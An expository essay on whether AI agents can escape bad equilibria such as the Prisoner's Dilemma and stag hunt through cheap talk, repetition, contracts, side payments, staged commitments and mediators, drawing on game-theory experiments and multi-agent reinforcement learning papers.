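# Whether AI agents can escape bad equilibria through communication, contracts and enforcement

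## Bad equilibria, and what talk alone can do about them

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each party's outcome depends on others' decisions as well as its own. It explains how a group can end up in a state that every member dislikes. For example, fishing crews may overfish a shared lake, or governments may loosen their laws one after another to attract business, even though each would prefer that everyone show restraint. This can happen without foolishness or ill will, because each party does the best it can given what the others are doing, and so has no reason to stop first.

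AI agents can fall into the same trap. An AI agent is software, now usually running on a large language model, that pursues a goal for a person or an organisation with little supervision. Such agents increasingly interact with one another. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a survey of what can go wrong when they do, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) expect most of these interactions to mix common and conflicting interests, as dealings between people do. Agents may also have stronger means of escape than people have. They might bind themselves in advance, read one another's code, or have software enforce their agreements. How much this can achieve depends on the kind of trap, and two small games show the main difference.

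### Two games with a bad outcome

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. The payoff is a number meant to sum up everything the player cares about, including any guilt they would feel about cheating a partner.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose once, and simultaneously, whether to cooperate or defect. The table shows the payoffs that *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used to test language-model agents, with the row player's payoff first in each cell.

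| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 2. If the partner cooperates, the player gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the partner defects, the player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting therefore strictly dominates cooperating, meaning that it gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does, so the player doesn't need to predict the partner's choice.

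Most games have no dominant actions, and for those the usual tool is the Nash equilibrium: a set of choices, one per player, from which no player gains by changing only its own choice. In symbols, writing $s_i$ for player $i$'s choice, $s_{-i}$ for everyone else's and $u_i$ for $i$'s payoff, the condition is

$$u_i(s_i, s_{-i}) \ge u_i(s_i', s_{-i})$$

for every player $i$ and every alternative $s_i'$. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many actions has at least one such equilibrium (players may have to randomise), a result that the background paper to the Nobel Prize (2005) in economics treats as the foundation for what followed. His proof carries no promise about quality. The only equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma is for both to defect, and a move from there to mutual cooperation would raise both payoffs from 1 to 2. Economists call a change that benefits someone and harms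 nobody a Pareto improvement. An equilibrium that every player would prefer to swap for some other feasible outcome is a bad equilibrium, and a game in which each player gains by not cooperating, though all do better if all cooperate, is a social dilemma.

The stag hunt looks similar but works differently. In the version that *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) takes from the game theorist Robert Aumann, two hunters, Artemis and Calliope, decide separately what to hunt. Catching a stag takes both of them. Rabbits are easy enough to catch alone, and slightly easier if the other hunter is after a stag.

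| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| **Artemis hunts stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Artemis hunts rabbits** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Here each hunter's best action depends on what the other does. If Calliope hunts stag, Artemis gets 9 from hunting stag and 8 from hunting rabbits, so she should hunt stag. If Calliope hunts rabbits, Artemis gets 7 from hunting rabbits and 0 from hunting stag, so she should hunt rabbits. Both hunting stag and both hunting rabbits are therefore Nash equilibria, and the second is a bad one. A game like this, which has several equilibria and in which players have difficulty arriving at the same one, is called a coordination game. Equilibrium selection is the process by which players come to play one of the equilibria.

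The hunters could easily get stuck hunting rabbits. Suppose Artemis believes that Calliope will hunt stag with probability $p$. Artemis's expected payoff is $9p$ from hunting stag and $8p + 7(1-p)$, or $7 + p$, from hunting rabbits, so stag is better only if $p$ exceeds 7/8. A hunter who is 80 per cent sure that her partner will hunt stag should still hunt rabbits. Game theorists call the rabbit equilibrium risk-dominant, because it is the safer choice under uncertainty, and the stag equilibrium payoff-dominant, because it gives both hunters a higher payoff.

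The two games therefore need different remedies. In the stag hunt, a player lacks only certainty that its partner will cooperate, so anything that provides that certainty will work. Certainty doesn't help in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because a player who knows its partner will cooperate will defect and collect 3. The incentives cause this problem, and it lasts until someone changes them. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) defines cooperation as the process by which a society picks beneficial equilibria and avoids harmful ones. This definition suits the stag hunt well, but a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma has only one equilibrium, so there is nothing to pick until the game changes.

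### Cheap talk

The players' simplest option is to talk first. Economists use the term cheap talk for messages that have no direct effect on payoffs and bind nobody. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, adds that nobody can verify them. Farrell and Rabin think such messages can still be useful, because people respond to them and those responses affect payoffs.

Farrell and Rabin's simplest case is two friends who want to eat together and can choose among three equally good restaurants. One says, "I'm off to Eatery 2." Farrell and Rabin propose two tests for whether the other should believe her. A message is self-committing if, once the listener believes it, the speaker has an incentive to do as she said. It is self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. The restaurant message passes both tests, so talk alone solves the friends'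 problem. If he believes her, he will go to Eatery 2, so she wants to go there too. If she were going elsewhere, she would have no reason to send him to the wrong place.

A promise to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma fails both tests. The speaker gains 2 from her partner's cooperation whether she cooperates (2 instead of 0) or defects (3 instead of 1), so she would make the promise in either case. If her partner believes her, she still does better by breaking it. A partner who believed her would also do better by defecting, which earns 3 against a cooperator instead of 2. People do sometimes cooperate after talking in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments. Farrell and Rabin's explanation is that many people enjoy mutual cooperation enough to want to cooperate whenever their partner does, and including that enjoyment in the payoffs makes the game a coordination problem.

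The stag hunt is the contested case. Artemis's message "I plan to hunt stag" is self-committing: if Calliope believes it, she will hunt stag, and then Artemis will want to do the same. Joseph Farrell argued in the 1980s that this is enough for Calliope to believe the message. Aumann disagreed in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990). Suppose Artemis has privately decided to hunt rabbits. She gets 8 if Calliope hunts stag and 7 if she does not, so she will still say she is hunting stag. Because Artemis sends the same message whichever she plans to hunt, it "conveys no information about what the players will do", as Aumann puts it in a passage quoted in Charness's *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (2000). If hunting rabbits paid 7 whatever Calliope did, Artemis would gain nothing by misleading her, and the objection would lose its force.

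Farrell's answer, which Charness also quotes, is that it matters whether a player settles on her move before or after choosing her message. If she settles on her move first, the message is only an attempt to persuade, and Aumann is right. If she speaks first, the case is less clear, because a speaker who expects to be believed has a good reason to hunt stag. Logic alone does not settle the question because, as Charness points out, it is internally consistent for hunters to believe such messages and also for them to ignore them.

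He studied the question in a laboratory in Barcelona with 252 people, most of them students. He paired them at random in each of ten rounds. In the sessions with messages, one member of each pair marked a slip of paper to say which action she intended to take. One of his three stag hunts used the payoffs above, multiplied by ten and paid in pesetas.

| Game and procedure | Senders who announced the cooperative action | Pairs in which both took it |
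|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, no message | – | 16% |
| Stag hunt, message and then action | 95% | 86% |
| Stag hunt, action and then message | 82% | 38% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, message and then action | 79% | 2% |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the students announced cooperation and then defected, and their partners expected this and defected too. The students therefore did not simply feel bound by what they had written, which rules out that explanation for the other results in the table. In the stag hunt, messages raised pairs' success rate from 16 to 86 per cent, even though they were uninformative by Aumann's argument. Much of that gain disappeared when senders were asked to choose their action before sending the message, as Farrell had suggested it would. This last result is noisy. Of the six groups, two hunted stag almost throughout and two soon gave up on it, and on the most conservative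 statistical test Charness found no significant difference between this procedure and having no messages.

An earlier experiment gave Aumann's argument more support. *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) had both players send messages at the same time, in a stag hunt where each strictly prefers the other to hunt stag. By Charness's account of their figures, players announced stag 81 per cent of the time and hunted it 42 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent without messages. Even when both had announced stag, only half of the choices that followed were stag. In a variant without the strict preference, 96 per cent were, as Aumann's argument predicts. Charness then ran the same payoffs with one-way messages and found both players hunting stag in 84 per cent of pairs, so the payoffs alone cannot explain the earlier result. Perhaps two simultaneous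 promises are harder to interpret than one, or perhaps the two groups of subjects differed in what they expected of each other. *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?* (Ellingsen and Östling, 2010) uses a theoretical model of inexperienced players and finds that letting both sides speak improves payoffs in some games and lowers them in others.

Aumann's claim was too strong as a forecast about people, but it is less clearly too strong for AI agents. Farrell and Rabin remark that people lie less, and question each other less, than game theory suggests they should. This habit probably contributed to the results in Barcelona, and an agent heavily optimised for its own payoff may not have it. Charness guessed that the order of message and action might make no difference among sophisticated players, though he did not say which of his two results such players would resemble.

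Talk has two further limits, even when nobody lies. The first is that ignoring it is always an equilibrium. If Calliope ignores what Artemis says, Artemis may as well talk nonsense, which gives Calliope good reason not to listen. Farrell and Rabin call this babbling and find it absurd among people who share a language, but rationality alone does not rule it out.

Talk is also limited when players prefer different good equilibria. In the battle of the sexes, a couple would rather spend the evening together than apart, but one prefers the opera and the other a boxing match. Meeting at either place gives a payoff of 2 to the one who prefers it and 1 to the other, while going separately gives both nothing. If each announces a favourite, each message is believable on its own, but the couple still has no agreed place to meet. Farrell showed that in a game with payoffs of this kind, cheap talk brings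 partial coordination, but even a small amount of conflict prevents full coordination. However, Farrell and Rabin cite a result of Rabin's that with enough rounds of talk, in every plausible equilibrium, each player can expect to do at least as well as if it had let the other choose the equilibrium.

Hammond and colleagues apply this division to AI. They use "miscoordination" for failures among agents with the same goal, and expect it to become less common as systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. They use "conflict" for failures among agents with different goals, where they think greater capability could make outcomes worse. The stag hunt above doesn't fit neatly into either category, since the hunters agree on the best outcome but still have a reason to mislead each other. The Prisoner's Dilemma is clearly a case of conflict, and the recent language models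 that Tewolde and colleagues tested almost always defected in one-shot versions of it.

### Changing the game

If talk doesn't change the players' incentives, they need a different game. That means changing the actions available, the payoffs, the information players have, the order in which they move, or whether they will meet again.

Having one player move first, in plain view, can remove the bad equilibrium in the Stag Hunt but not in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If Calliope sees Artemis set off after the stag, she earns 9 by joining her and 8 by hunting rabbits, so she joins. Artemis can work this out, so she goes after the stag. There is still a Nash equilibrium in which Calliope plans to hunt rabbits whatever Artemis does, and Artemis, expecting this, hunts rabbits too. But Calliope's plan is an empty threat, because she would not carry it out once Artemis had gone after the stag. Game theorists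 rule out such threats by requiring a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the players' strategies also form an equilibrium from every later point in the game. The only subgame perfect equilibrium here is the one in which both hunt the stag. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, moving in sequence does not help, because the second player defects whatever the first player does.

Information alone doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma either. Tewolde and colleagues list three familiar devices that leave defection dominant: cheap talk, letting one player commit to its action in advance, and having a third party send the players correlated advice. None of them makes either player's cooperation depend on the other's. If an agent could bind itself to cooperate if and only if its partner does, the partner would get 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it would no longer have a reason to defect.

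Several of the tools available to AI agents create that kind of dependence. A commitment is a restriction on one's own future choices that others can see and rely on. A side payment is a transfer between players that depends on what they do in the game. A contract is an agreement on side payments or permitted actions. It takes effect once the parties accept it, and someone or something then enforces it. A mediator is a third party that players may allow to decide for them, using a rule published in advance. For instance, it might cooperate for both players if both hand over their decisions, but defect for a player who is the only one to do so.

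Repeated play can sustain cooperation without such mechanisms. In his Nobel lecture, Aumann said the theory of repeated games accounts for cooperation, trust, revenge and threats among players who care only about their own payoffs. Suppose that after every round of the Prisoner's Dilemma there is a chance $\delta$ of another, and that both players follow the grim trigger strategy: cooperate until the partner defects, then defect forever. Continuing to cooperate yields 2 per round, for an expected total of $2/(1-\delta)$. Defecting at once yields 3 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of $3 + \delta/(1-\delta)$. Cooperation holds if $\delta$ is at least one half.

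Deploying a powerful AI system can also change the game without anyone planning it. Trivedi and colleagues note that such a system alters which strategies are available, what others can observe and which adaptations are beneficial, and that these changes can move a group to a worse equilibrium as well as a better one.

### Adding a good equilibrium, or removing the bad one

A change to a game can add a good equilibrium, so that self-interested players could sustain mutual cooperation, and it may also remove the bad one, so that mutual defection is no longer stable. Much of the optimism about AI agents rests on results showing only that a good equilibrium exists. Tewolde and colleagues prove one such result for repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts. If some outcome is better for every player than a given Nash equilibrium of the original game, then each of these mechanisms has a subgame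 perfect equilibrium with the payoffs of that better outcome, although for repetition and reputation this holds only if further rounds are likely enough. They also note that it remains a subgame perfect equilibrium for everyone to defect throughout and turn down any contract on offer.

The repeated game shows what this amounts to. Set the chance of another round at 0.8, the value in Tewolde and colleagues' experiments, which makes five rounds on average, and let each player choose between the grim trigger and defecting always. The expected totals are:

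| | Partner plays grim trigger | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Grim trigger** | 10, 10 | 4, 7 |
| **Always defect** | 7, 4 | 5, 5 |

Repetition has turned the game into a stag hunt, so the problem is now equilibrium selection rather than incentives. The problem is fairly mild, because grim trigger is the better choice for any player who thinks its partner has more than a one-in-four chance of playing it too. But with the new equilibrium, Aumann's objection applies again. A player who plans to always defect still gets more from a partner who trusts it (7 rather than 5), so it has a reason to promise cooperation. Farrell and Rabin noticed the same problem with two firms that propose to each other that they restrict output.

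A mediator with the rule described above also leaves the bad equilibrium in place. If the other player defects without using the mediator, a player gets 1 whether they hand over the decision or defect themselves, so a player who expects defection gains nothing by using the mediator.

A contract can eliminate mutual defection as an equilibrium, but only once it is in force. If it obliges any defector to pay its partner 2, cooperating earns 2 whatever the partner does and defecting earns 1, so cooperation is dominant. But if the contract needs both signatures and the partner is not going to sign, signing alone changes nothing. Both players refusing to sign and then defecting is therefore an equilibrium of the larger game that includes the signing. Tewolde and colleagues, citing a 2024 paper by Haupt and others, report that under certain forms of contracting every subgame perfect equilibrium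 achieves the greatest possible total payoff, though the players may end up with very unequal shares of it.

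## Contracts, side payments and mediators: the case that agents can bargain their way out

The idea that contracts could remove bad equilibria goes back to the economist Ronald Coase. He argued in 1960 that people whose actions harm one another can bargain their way to an efficient outcome, where nobody can gain without somebody else losing. Suppose smoke from a factory costs a nearby laundry 10 a week, and a filter would cost the factory 4. On its own, the factory has no reason to buy the filter. But the laundry would pay up to 10 to stop the smoke, and the factory would accept anything above 4, so at a price of 7 each gains 3. *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2000) generalizes this reasoning. If an action is worth $x$ to one party and costs the other $y$, with $x > y$, then any payment $z$ with $x \ge z \ge y$ gives both a reason to agree.

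A bad equilibrium seems easy to bargain out of, because every player would prefer some other outcome, and moving there creates a gain they can divide. Any player can propose a deal that gives everyone a share, and a player who blocks it hurts itself. If negotiating takes no time, effort or money and agreements are binding, the players should keep making deals until no such gain is left. People already do this, slowly and at some expense. Jackson and Wilkie mention employers that match their staff's gifts to charity, and international fishing and pollution agreements that include promises of payment. AI agents might do it much faster, since software can exchange many offers in the time people need to arrange a meeting, and can transfer a promised payment automatically.

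Jackson and Wilkie name three premises of the argument: rights are well defined, so everyone knows where they stand without a deal; bargaining is free; and all parties have the same information. Their own model adds a court or other third party that can see what players did and make them pay what they promised. The argument also assumes that a contract can mention every action that matters, that everyone affected takes part in the bargaining, and that players accept any deal that leaves them better off than no deal.

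The premise about information is a well-known weak point. *Bargaining Mechanisms for One-Way Games* (2015) notes that a victim who knows the polluter's payoffs can work out the smallest payment that will stop the pollution, and that the result fails when payoffs are private. Even if the players know everything about one another and contracts are perfectly enforceable, whether they reach the efficient outcome depends on how they bargain.

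### A contract for the Prisoner's Dilemma

The preprint *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022) uses a simple contract for the Prisoner's Dilemma, under which a player who defects against a cooperator pays the cooperator 1.5. With the payoffs from the previous section, a lone defector keeps 1.5 of its 3, and the cooperator gets 1.5 instead of 0.

| Contract in force | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
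|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **Defect** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating is now the dominant action, since it earns 2 instead of 1.5 against a cooperator and 1.5 instead of 1 against a defector. Both agents therefore cooperate, and neither has to pay. Any payment above 1 would have the same effect, because if a lone defector pays $t$, cooperating is better against a cooperator when $2 > 3 - t$ and better against a defector when $t > 1$.

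The players still have to sign. Suppose they decide simultaneously whether to sign, and the contract takes effect only if both do. If both sign, they cooperate. Otherwise, they play the original game and defect.

| | Partner signs | Partner refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Sign** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Refuse** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Both players signing the contract is an equilibrium, but so is both refusing, as the previous section noted. Requiring subgame perfection doesn't rule out mutual refusal, because it involves no empty threat. Without a contract, defecting is each player's best action.

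This trap is much easier to escape than the original one. Signing weakly dominates refusing, meaning it is never worse and sometimes better. A lone signatory loses nothing, so a player should sign if it sees even a small chance that its partner will, whereas the hunters in the stag hunt needed to be more than 7/8 sure of each other. If signing reduces a player's payoff by a small amount $c$, for example through a fee or the computing time needed to check the terms, the player should sign when it thinks the chance of its partner signing is above $c$, which is one in twenty when $c = 0.05$.

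Having the players sign one after the other removes the refusal equilibrium. If the first player has signed, the second gets 2 by signing and 1 by refusing, so it signs. The first player can predict this, so it signs too.

Contracts need not involve payments between the players. Fligler (2026), in *Preplay Losing Contracts*, proposes that a defector should simply lose something. In his example, two suspects agree before their interrogation that whoever confesses will serve six extra years. The loss has to exceed the most that a player could gain by defecting:

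$$r_i > \max_{k}\,\big[u_i(\text{defect}, k) - u_i(\text{cooperate}, k)\big]$$

where $k$ stands for the partner's action. In the game above, defecting always gains a player exactly 1, so any loss greater than 1 is enough. This design has advantages in large groups. Nobody has to decide which of the other players should receive a defector's payment. It also deters groups from defecting together. Two members who defect and owe each other compensation could cancel the debts, but they cannot recover something that the contract destroys. The drawback is that if someone defects by mistake, the loss benefits nobody.

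Fligler requires all players to sign before the contract takes effect. Signing is then weakly dominant, not strictly dominant as Fligler claims, because a lone signature changes nothing. Everyone refusing therefore remains an equilibrium here too. The requirement is still important because if a player's own penalty applied whether or not its partner had signed, the player would have to cooperate against a defector and would get 0.

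### When every equilibrium is efficient

A stronger result holds when one agent proposes a contract before play begins and the contract takes effect only if everyone accepts. The contract specifies transfers of reward that depend on what happens in the game. *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of the preprint, proves the result for Markov games. In a Markov game, the players' actions at each step determine both their immediate rewards and the state of the world at the next step.

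By their theorem, if the agents can observe the game fully and the set of contracts they can propose is rich enough, every subgame perfect equilibrium of the extended game produces the greatest possible total reward. Contracts therefore eliminate the bad equilibrium under these conditions, whereas the previous section's results for repetition, reputation and mediators showed only that a good equilibrium exists alongside it.

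The Prisoner's Dilemma shows why. Without a deal, each player gets 1. The responder can always secure that 1 by refusing, and the most the two can earn together is 4, so the proposer can never get more than 3. A suitable contract gives it exactly that. For instance, the responder could owe the proposer 1 if both cooperate and 2.5 if it defects alone, while the proposer owes 1.5 if it defects alone. Cooperation is then dominant for both, and they end up with 3 and 1. Since the proposer can have 3, it won't settle for less, and it can only get 3 if the total is 4. Any inefficiency would come out of the proposer's own share, so in equilibrium there is none. In general, if $W^*$ is the greatest possible total and $v_j$ is what player $j$ gets without a deal, the proposer gets

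$$W^* - \sum_{j \ne \text{proposer}} v_j.$$

In the only subgame perfect equilibrium, the responder accepts this contract, which leaves it with exactly 1, even though it gains nothing by accepting. If it refused, the proposer would need to offer more, and the responder would accept any larger offer. But there is no smallest improvement, so the proposer would have no best offer, and refusal cannot be part of an equilibrium.

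Two players cannot get stuck in mutual refusal, because the responder sees the offer and alone decides whether the contract takes effect. With three or more players, mutual refusal might persist if several responders answer simultaneously and the contract needs all of them to accept. Each may then refuse because it expects another to refuse. The proof in *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* doesn't discuss this case. Having the responders answer one after another would solve the problem, as it does when two players sign in turn.

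The condition that contracts be rich enough also matters. If the largest transfer available in the Prisoner's Dilemma were 0.5, a lone defector would still keep 2.5, and no contract would help. More generally, Haupt and colleagues show that a richer set of contracts leads to higher welfare even when the agents only partly observe the game, though a social optimum is then no longer guaranteed.

The theorem guarantees efficiency but not fairness. The proposer takes the whole gain from cooperation, so it matters a great deal who gets to propose. A contract designer who cares about equality could choose different terms. In *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types*, Tłuczek, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026) simulated a principal, a party that sets contract terms for others, with fairness as one of its aims. It learned contracts that gave every agent the same terms and equalised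 outcomes in a social dilemma without reducing efficiency. But a purely self-interested proposer has no reason to offer such terms.

Voluntary gifts are a looser alternative to contracts. Researchers have let learning agents give some of their reward to others at any time, hoping they would use these gifts to reward good behaviour. Among self-interested agents, this fails in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Once a partner has cooperated, an agent gains nothing by giving up some of its reward, so it gives nothing. The partner can foresee this and defects. A contract works because it fixes the transfer before anyone acts, when the transfer can still influence what they do.

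### Learning to use contracts

A theorem about equilibria doesn't show that real agents will find them. Haupt and colleagues tested whether they do using reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn more of a numerical reward. Contracts help agents little until they learn how to behave under them. Early in training, an agent may sign a good contract, gain nothing because neither side has learned to cooperate, and learn to avoid contracts. If it then refuses every offer, it never gets the experience it would need to learn that contracts can help.

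The proposed solution, Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning (MOCA), trains agents in two stages. In the first, the training program imposes randomly drawn contracts on the agents so that they learn how to act under each. In the second, the agents keep that behaviour and learn which contracts to propose and accept, since they now have a good idea of what each contract is worth to them.

The experiments involved groups of two, four and eight agents. Some used single-move games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, while others simulated traffic, pollution or a shared resource over many steps. In the pollution game, a contract could pay agents for cleaning up, which benefits everyone but which each agent would prefer to leave to others. According to the preprint, standard learning algorithms learned socially optimal behaviour once contracts were available. The gains in total reward appear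 only in charts, without stated figures.

These results are encouraging evidence that agents can learn to use contracts, but the task was easier than open bargaining would be. The researchers designed the form of the contract for each environment, and the agents mainly had to settle its size. Enforcement was perfect because it was built into the simulation. The preprint also reports that the approach can fail when two agents can propose contracts. This is a serious limitation because real-world agents would not usually agree to let only one of them make proposals.

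### Promises that need no consent

Jackson and Wilkie (2005) studied what happens when every player has the same power to make promises. In their model, the players simultaneously announce binding payments of the form "if these actions are played, I will pay you this much". The recipient doesn't have to agree. Everyone sees the promises and then plays the game with the new payoffs. Jackson and Wilkie found that the outcome is often inefficient, even though Coase's argument seems to apply in full because information is complete, contracts cost nothing to write and enforcement is perfect.

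Their leading example is a public good, something that benefits everyone no matter who pays for it. Each of two players can contribute one unit at a cost of 5. The first unit is worth 4 to each player and the second is worth 3.

| | Other contributes | Other does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Contribute** | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| **Do not contribute** | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and Coase's reasoning suggests an obvious remedy: each player could promise to pay the other 2 for contributing, which is the amount a player gains by letting the other contribute alone. If both promise this and contribute, the payments cancel and each ends up with 2. A player who stops contributing gets 4 but still has to pay 2, so it gains nothing.

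But a player can do better by making different promises. Suppose the column player has promised the row player 2 for contributing. The row player can cancel this by promising to hand the 2 back, and can also promise the column player 1.01 for contributing alone. The row player now prefers not to contribute, whatever the column player does. The column player expects this and contributes alone, because that gives it 0.01 instead of 0. The row player ends up with 2.99, compared with the 2 it would have had from mutual cooperation.

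Either player can do this. With two players, each can undo the other's promises in the same way and so always secure what it could get if it alone made promises, which here is almost 3. Each would rather pay the other to do all the work than share it. Both would therefore need almost 3 to accept an agreement, but the largest total available is 4, so no set of promises can make mutual contribution an equilibrium.

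The standard Prisoner's Dilemma from the previous section narrowly avoids this problem. A player who defects and pays its partner slightly over 1 to cooperate ends up with slightly under 2, which is no better than mutual cooperation. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) uses this game, with all payoffs shifted by 2, to show that players can support cooperation by each promising to pay the other 1. But if being the only defector were worth even slightly more, each player could secure more than its share of the mutual gain, and the agreement would fail. Jackson and Wilkie find efficient outcomes in some versions of the tragedy of the commons and of price competition between firms, but not when people contribute voluntarily to a public good or when firms compete by choosing quantities. Their results are more favorable for three or more players.

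Promises can even spoil a game that had an efficient equilibrium. Geffner and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight.

| | Column swerves | Column goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Row swerves** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| **Row goes straight** | 2, 0 | −10, −10 |

The players' combined payoff is highest when the row player swerves and the column player goes straight. This outcome is an equilibrium, and it gives them 1 and 2 respectively. But the row player can promise to pay 20 if, and only if, that happens. Swerving in front of a driver who goes straight would then leave it with −19, which is worse than a crash, so the row player will go straight whatever the column player does. The column player has to swerve to avoid a crash, so the row player never pays the 20. The row player gets 2 instead of 1, and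 the column player gets 0 instead of 2.

The row player's seemingly generous offer is a way to bind itself. *Non-cooperative games with preplay negotiations* (2012) describes how a player who offers to pay for an outcome encourages others to do their part in it, but may weaken its own incentive to do the same. In Chicken, the row player makes the offer in order to weaken that incentive.

The result changes when contracts require consent. *Two-player preplay negotiation games with conditional offers* (2013) describes a later model by Ellingsen and Paltseva in which players propose contracts, decide which to sign, and then play. This game always has efficient equilibria. The column player in Chicken, for example, would not sign a contract whose only effect is to force it to swerve. Coase's argument is therefore stronger for agreements than for one-sided promises, but AI agents that can bind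 themselves could presumably make both kinds of commitment.

### Commitments in small steps

Geffner and colleagues look for a way to allow one-sided promises and still get efficient outcomes. They first consider letting the players vote, after all promises are public, on whether to cancel all of them. This works in theory, because anyone the promises would harm can return everyone to the original game. But it assumes that players can cancel one another's binding commitments, which Geffner and colleagues regard as unrealistic.

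Geffner and colleagues instead limit how much each player can promise at a time. In each round, every player can add binding promises, up to a small cap, to pay another player or to destroy some of its own payoff if a given outcome occurs. The players then vote on whether to continue. If anyone votes to stop, they play the game with the promises made so far in force. Geffner and colleagues compare this to disarmament talks in which countries give up their weapons gradually, so that no country is ever exposed to a sudden attack.

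One of their examples shows why small steps matter.

| | Player 2 chooses A | Player 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses A** | 0, 0 | −2, −2 |
| **Player 1 chooses B** | −2, −2 | 10, −3 |

In the only equilibrium, both players choose A. If both chose B, their combined payoff would be 7, but player 2 would need compensation. If player 1 can make any promise it likes in a single round, it will offer too little. It can commit itself to B by promising to pay player 2 a large sum if it chooses A instead. Player 2 then gets −2 from A and −3 from B, so a payment of slightly more than 1 is enough to make it choose B. Player 2 ends up with slightly more than −2, which is less than it would have received if promises had been impossible.

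Now suppose nobody can promise more than 1 per round. In each of six rounds, player 1 promises player 2 an extra 1 if both choose B. This changes the payoffs when both choose B from 10 and −3 to 4 and 3, and both then choose B. If player 1 departs from the plan at any point, player 2 stops the process and both choose A, for a payoff of 0. Player 1 cannot escape this punishment with one large promise, because a player who moves away from A alone loses 2 and promises are capped at 1.

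Geffner and colleagues prove a general version for any finite game whose payoffs all the players know. Their result covers any division of the greatest possible total that gives every player strictly more than it gets in some starting Nash equilibrium. If the cap is small enough, the staged process has a subgame perfect equilibrium with exactly that division. The starting equilibrium must also be non-degenerate, a technical condition that excludes cases where one tiny promise could destroy it. In their example of such a case, both players start with 5 and could both have 6, but the first can use a tiny promise to eliminate the starting equilibrium and force an outcome worth at least 9 to itself and 2 to the other. They add that the vast majority of equilibria satisfy the condition.

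Each round changes little, so the process can take many rounds. The number grows in proportion to $1/\delta$, where $\delta$ is the cap. This would be tedious for human negotiators but may be only a minor drawback for software.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players could use the same process to build up a penalty. With a cap of 0.1, each player adds 0.1 per round to the amount it will lose if it defects while its partner cooperates. If either player fails to add its 0.1 in a round, both stop and defect. After eleven rounds a lone defector gets 1.9, less than the 2 it would get by cooperating, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. The game is now a stag hunt, and mutual defection is still an equilibrium too, because the penalty doesn't apply when both defect and a player who cooperates alone still gets 0.

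The theorem therefore shows that a good equilibrium exists but leaves open whether the players will reach it, as Geffner and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that the danger is limited because they provide explicit instructions for each equilibrium, so agents don't have to discover the process themselves. A default rule such as an equal split could settle which division to aim for. Any player can also stop the process after the first small promises, so it cannot leave anyone much worse off than the original equilibrium. Geffner and colleagues also cite evidence that rational players tend to avoid inefficient outcomes when their incentives are aligned.

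That last point is hard to reconcile with their own construction. In the example with A and B, player 1 might stop after four promises, when choosing B would give it 6 and player 2 would get 1. The plan tells both to choose A as a punishment and get nothing. But choosing B is an equilibrium by then, and both would prefer it. If rational players avoid inefficient outcomes, they will choose B, and player 1 will pay 4 instead of 6. The agreed division therefore depends on the players being willing to punish each other at their own expense.

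### Mediators and sponsors

Geffner and colleagues point out that the staged process is a kind of mediation, because someone has to record the promises, count the votes and enforce the payments. Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz studied the more powerful kind of mediator introduced in the previous section, which acts for any player who hands over its decision. This mediator cannot force anybody to take part and makes no payments.

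Under the rule given there (cooperate if both players hand over, otherwise defect), each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma has three options.

| | Partner hands over | Partner defects itself | Partner cooperates itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hand over** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Defect oneself** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Cooperate oneself** | 0, 3 | 0, 3 | 2, 2 |

Handing the move to the mediator is never worse than defecting, and it is better if the partner does the same. Nobody can exploit a player who uses the mediator, because the mediator cooperates only when it controls both sides. The bad equilibrium remains, but a player risks nothing by trying to leave it, as with the contract that both players had to sign.

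Mediators of this kind are simpler than contracts because nobody has to measure the players' payoffs in money, watch what they do or collect fines. But a mediator without payments cannot compensate anyone. In the game with A and B above, no outcome gives player 2 more than 0, so player 2 would never let a mediator choose B for it. A contract could solve this with a transfer. Geffner and colleagues note that mediators able to act for players can also produce equilibria that hold up when several players deviate together.

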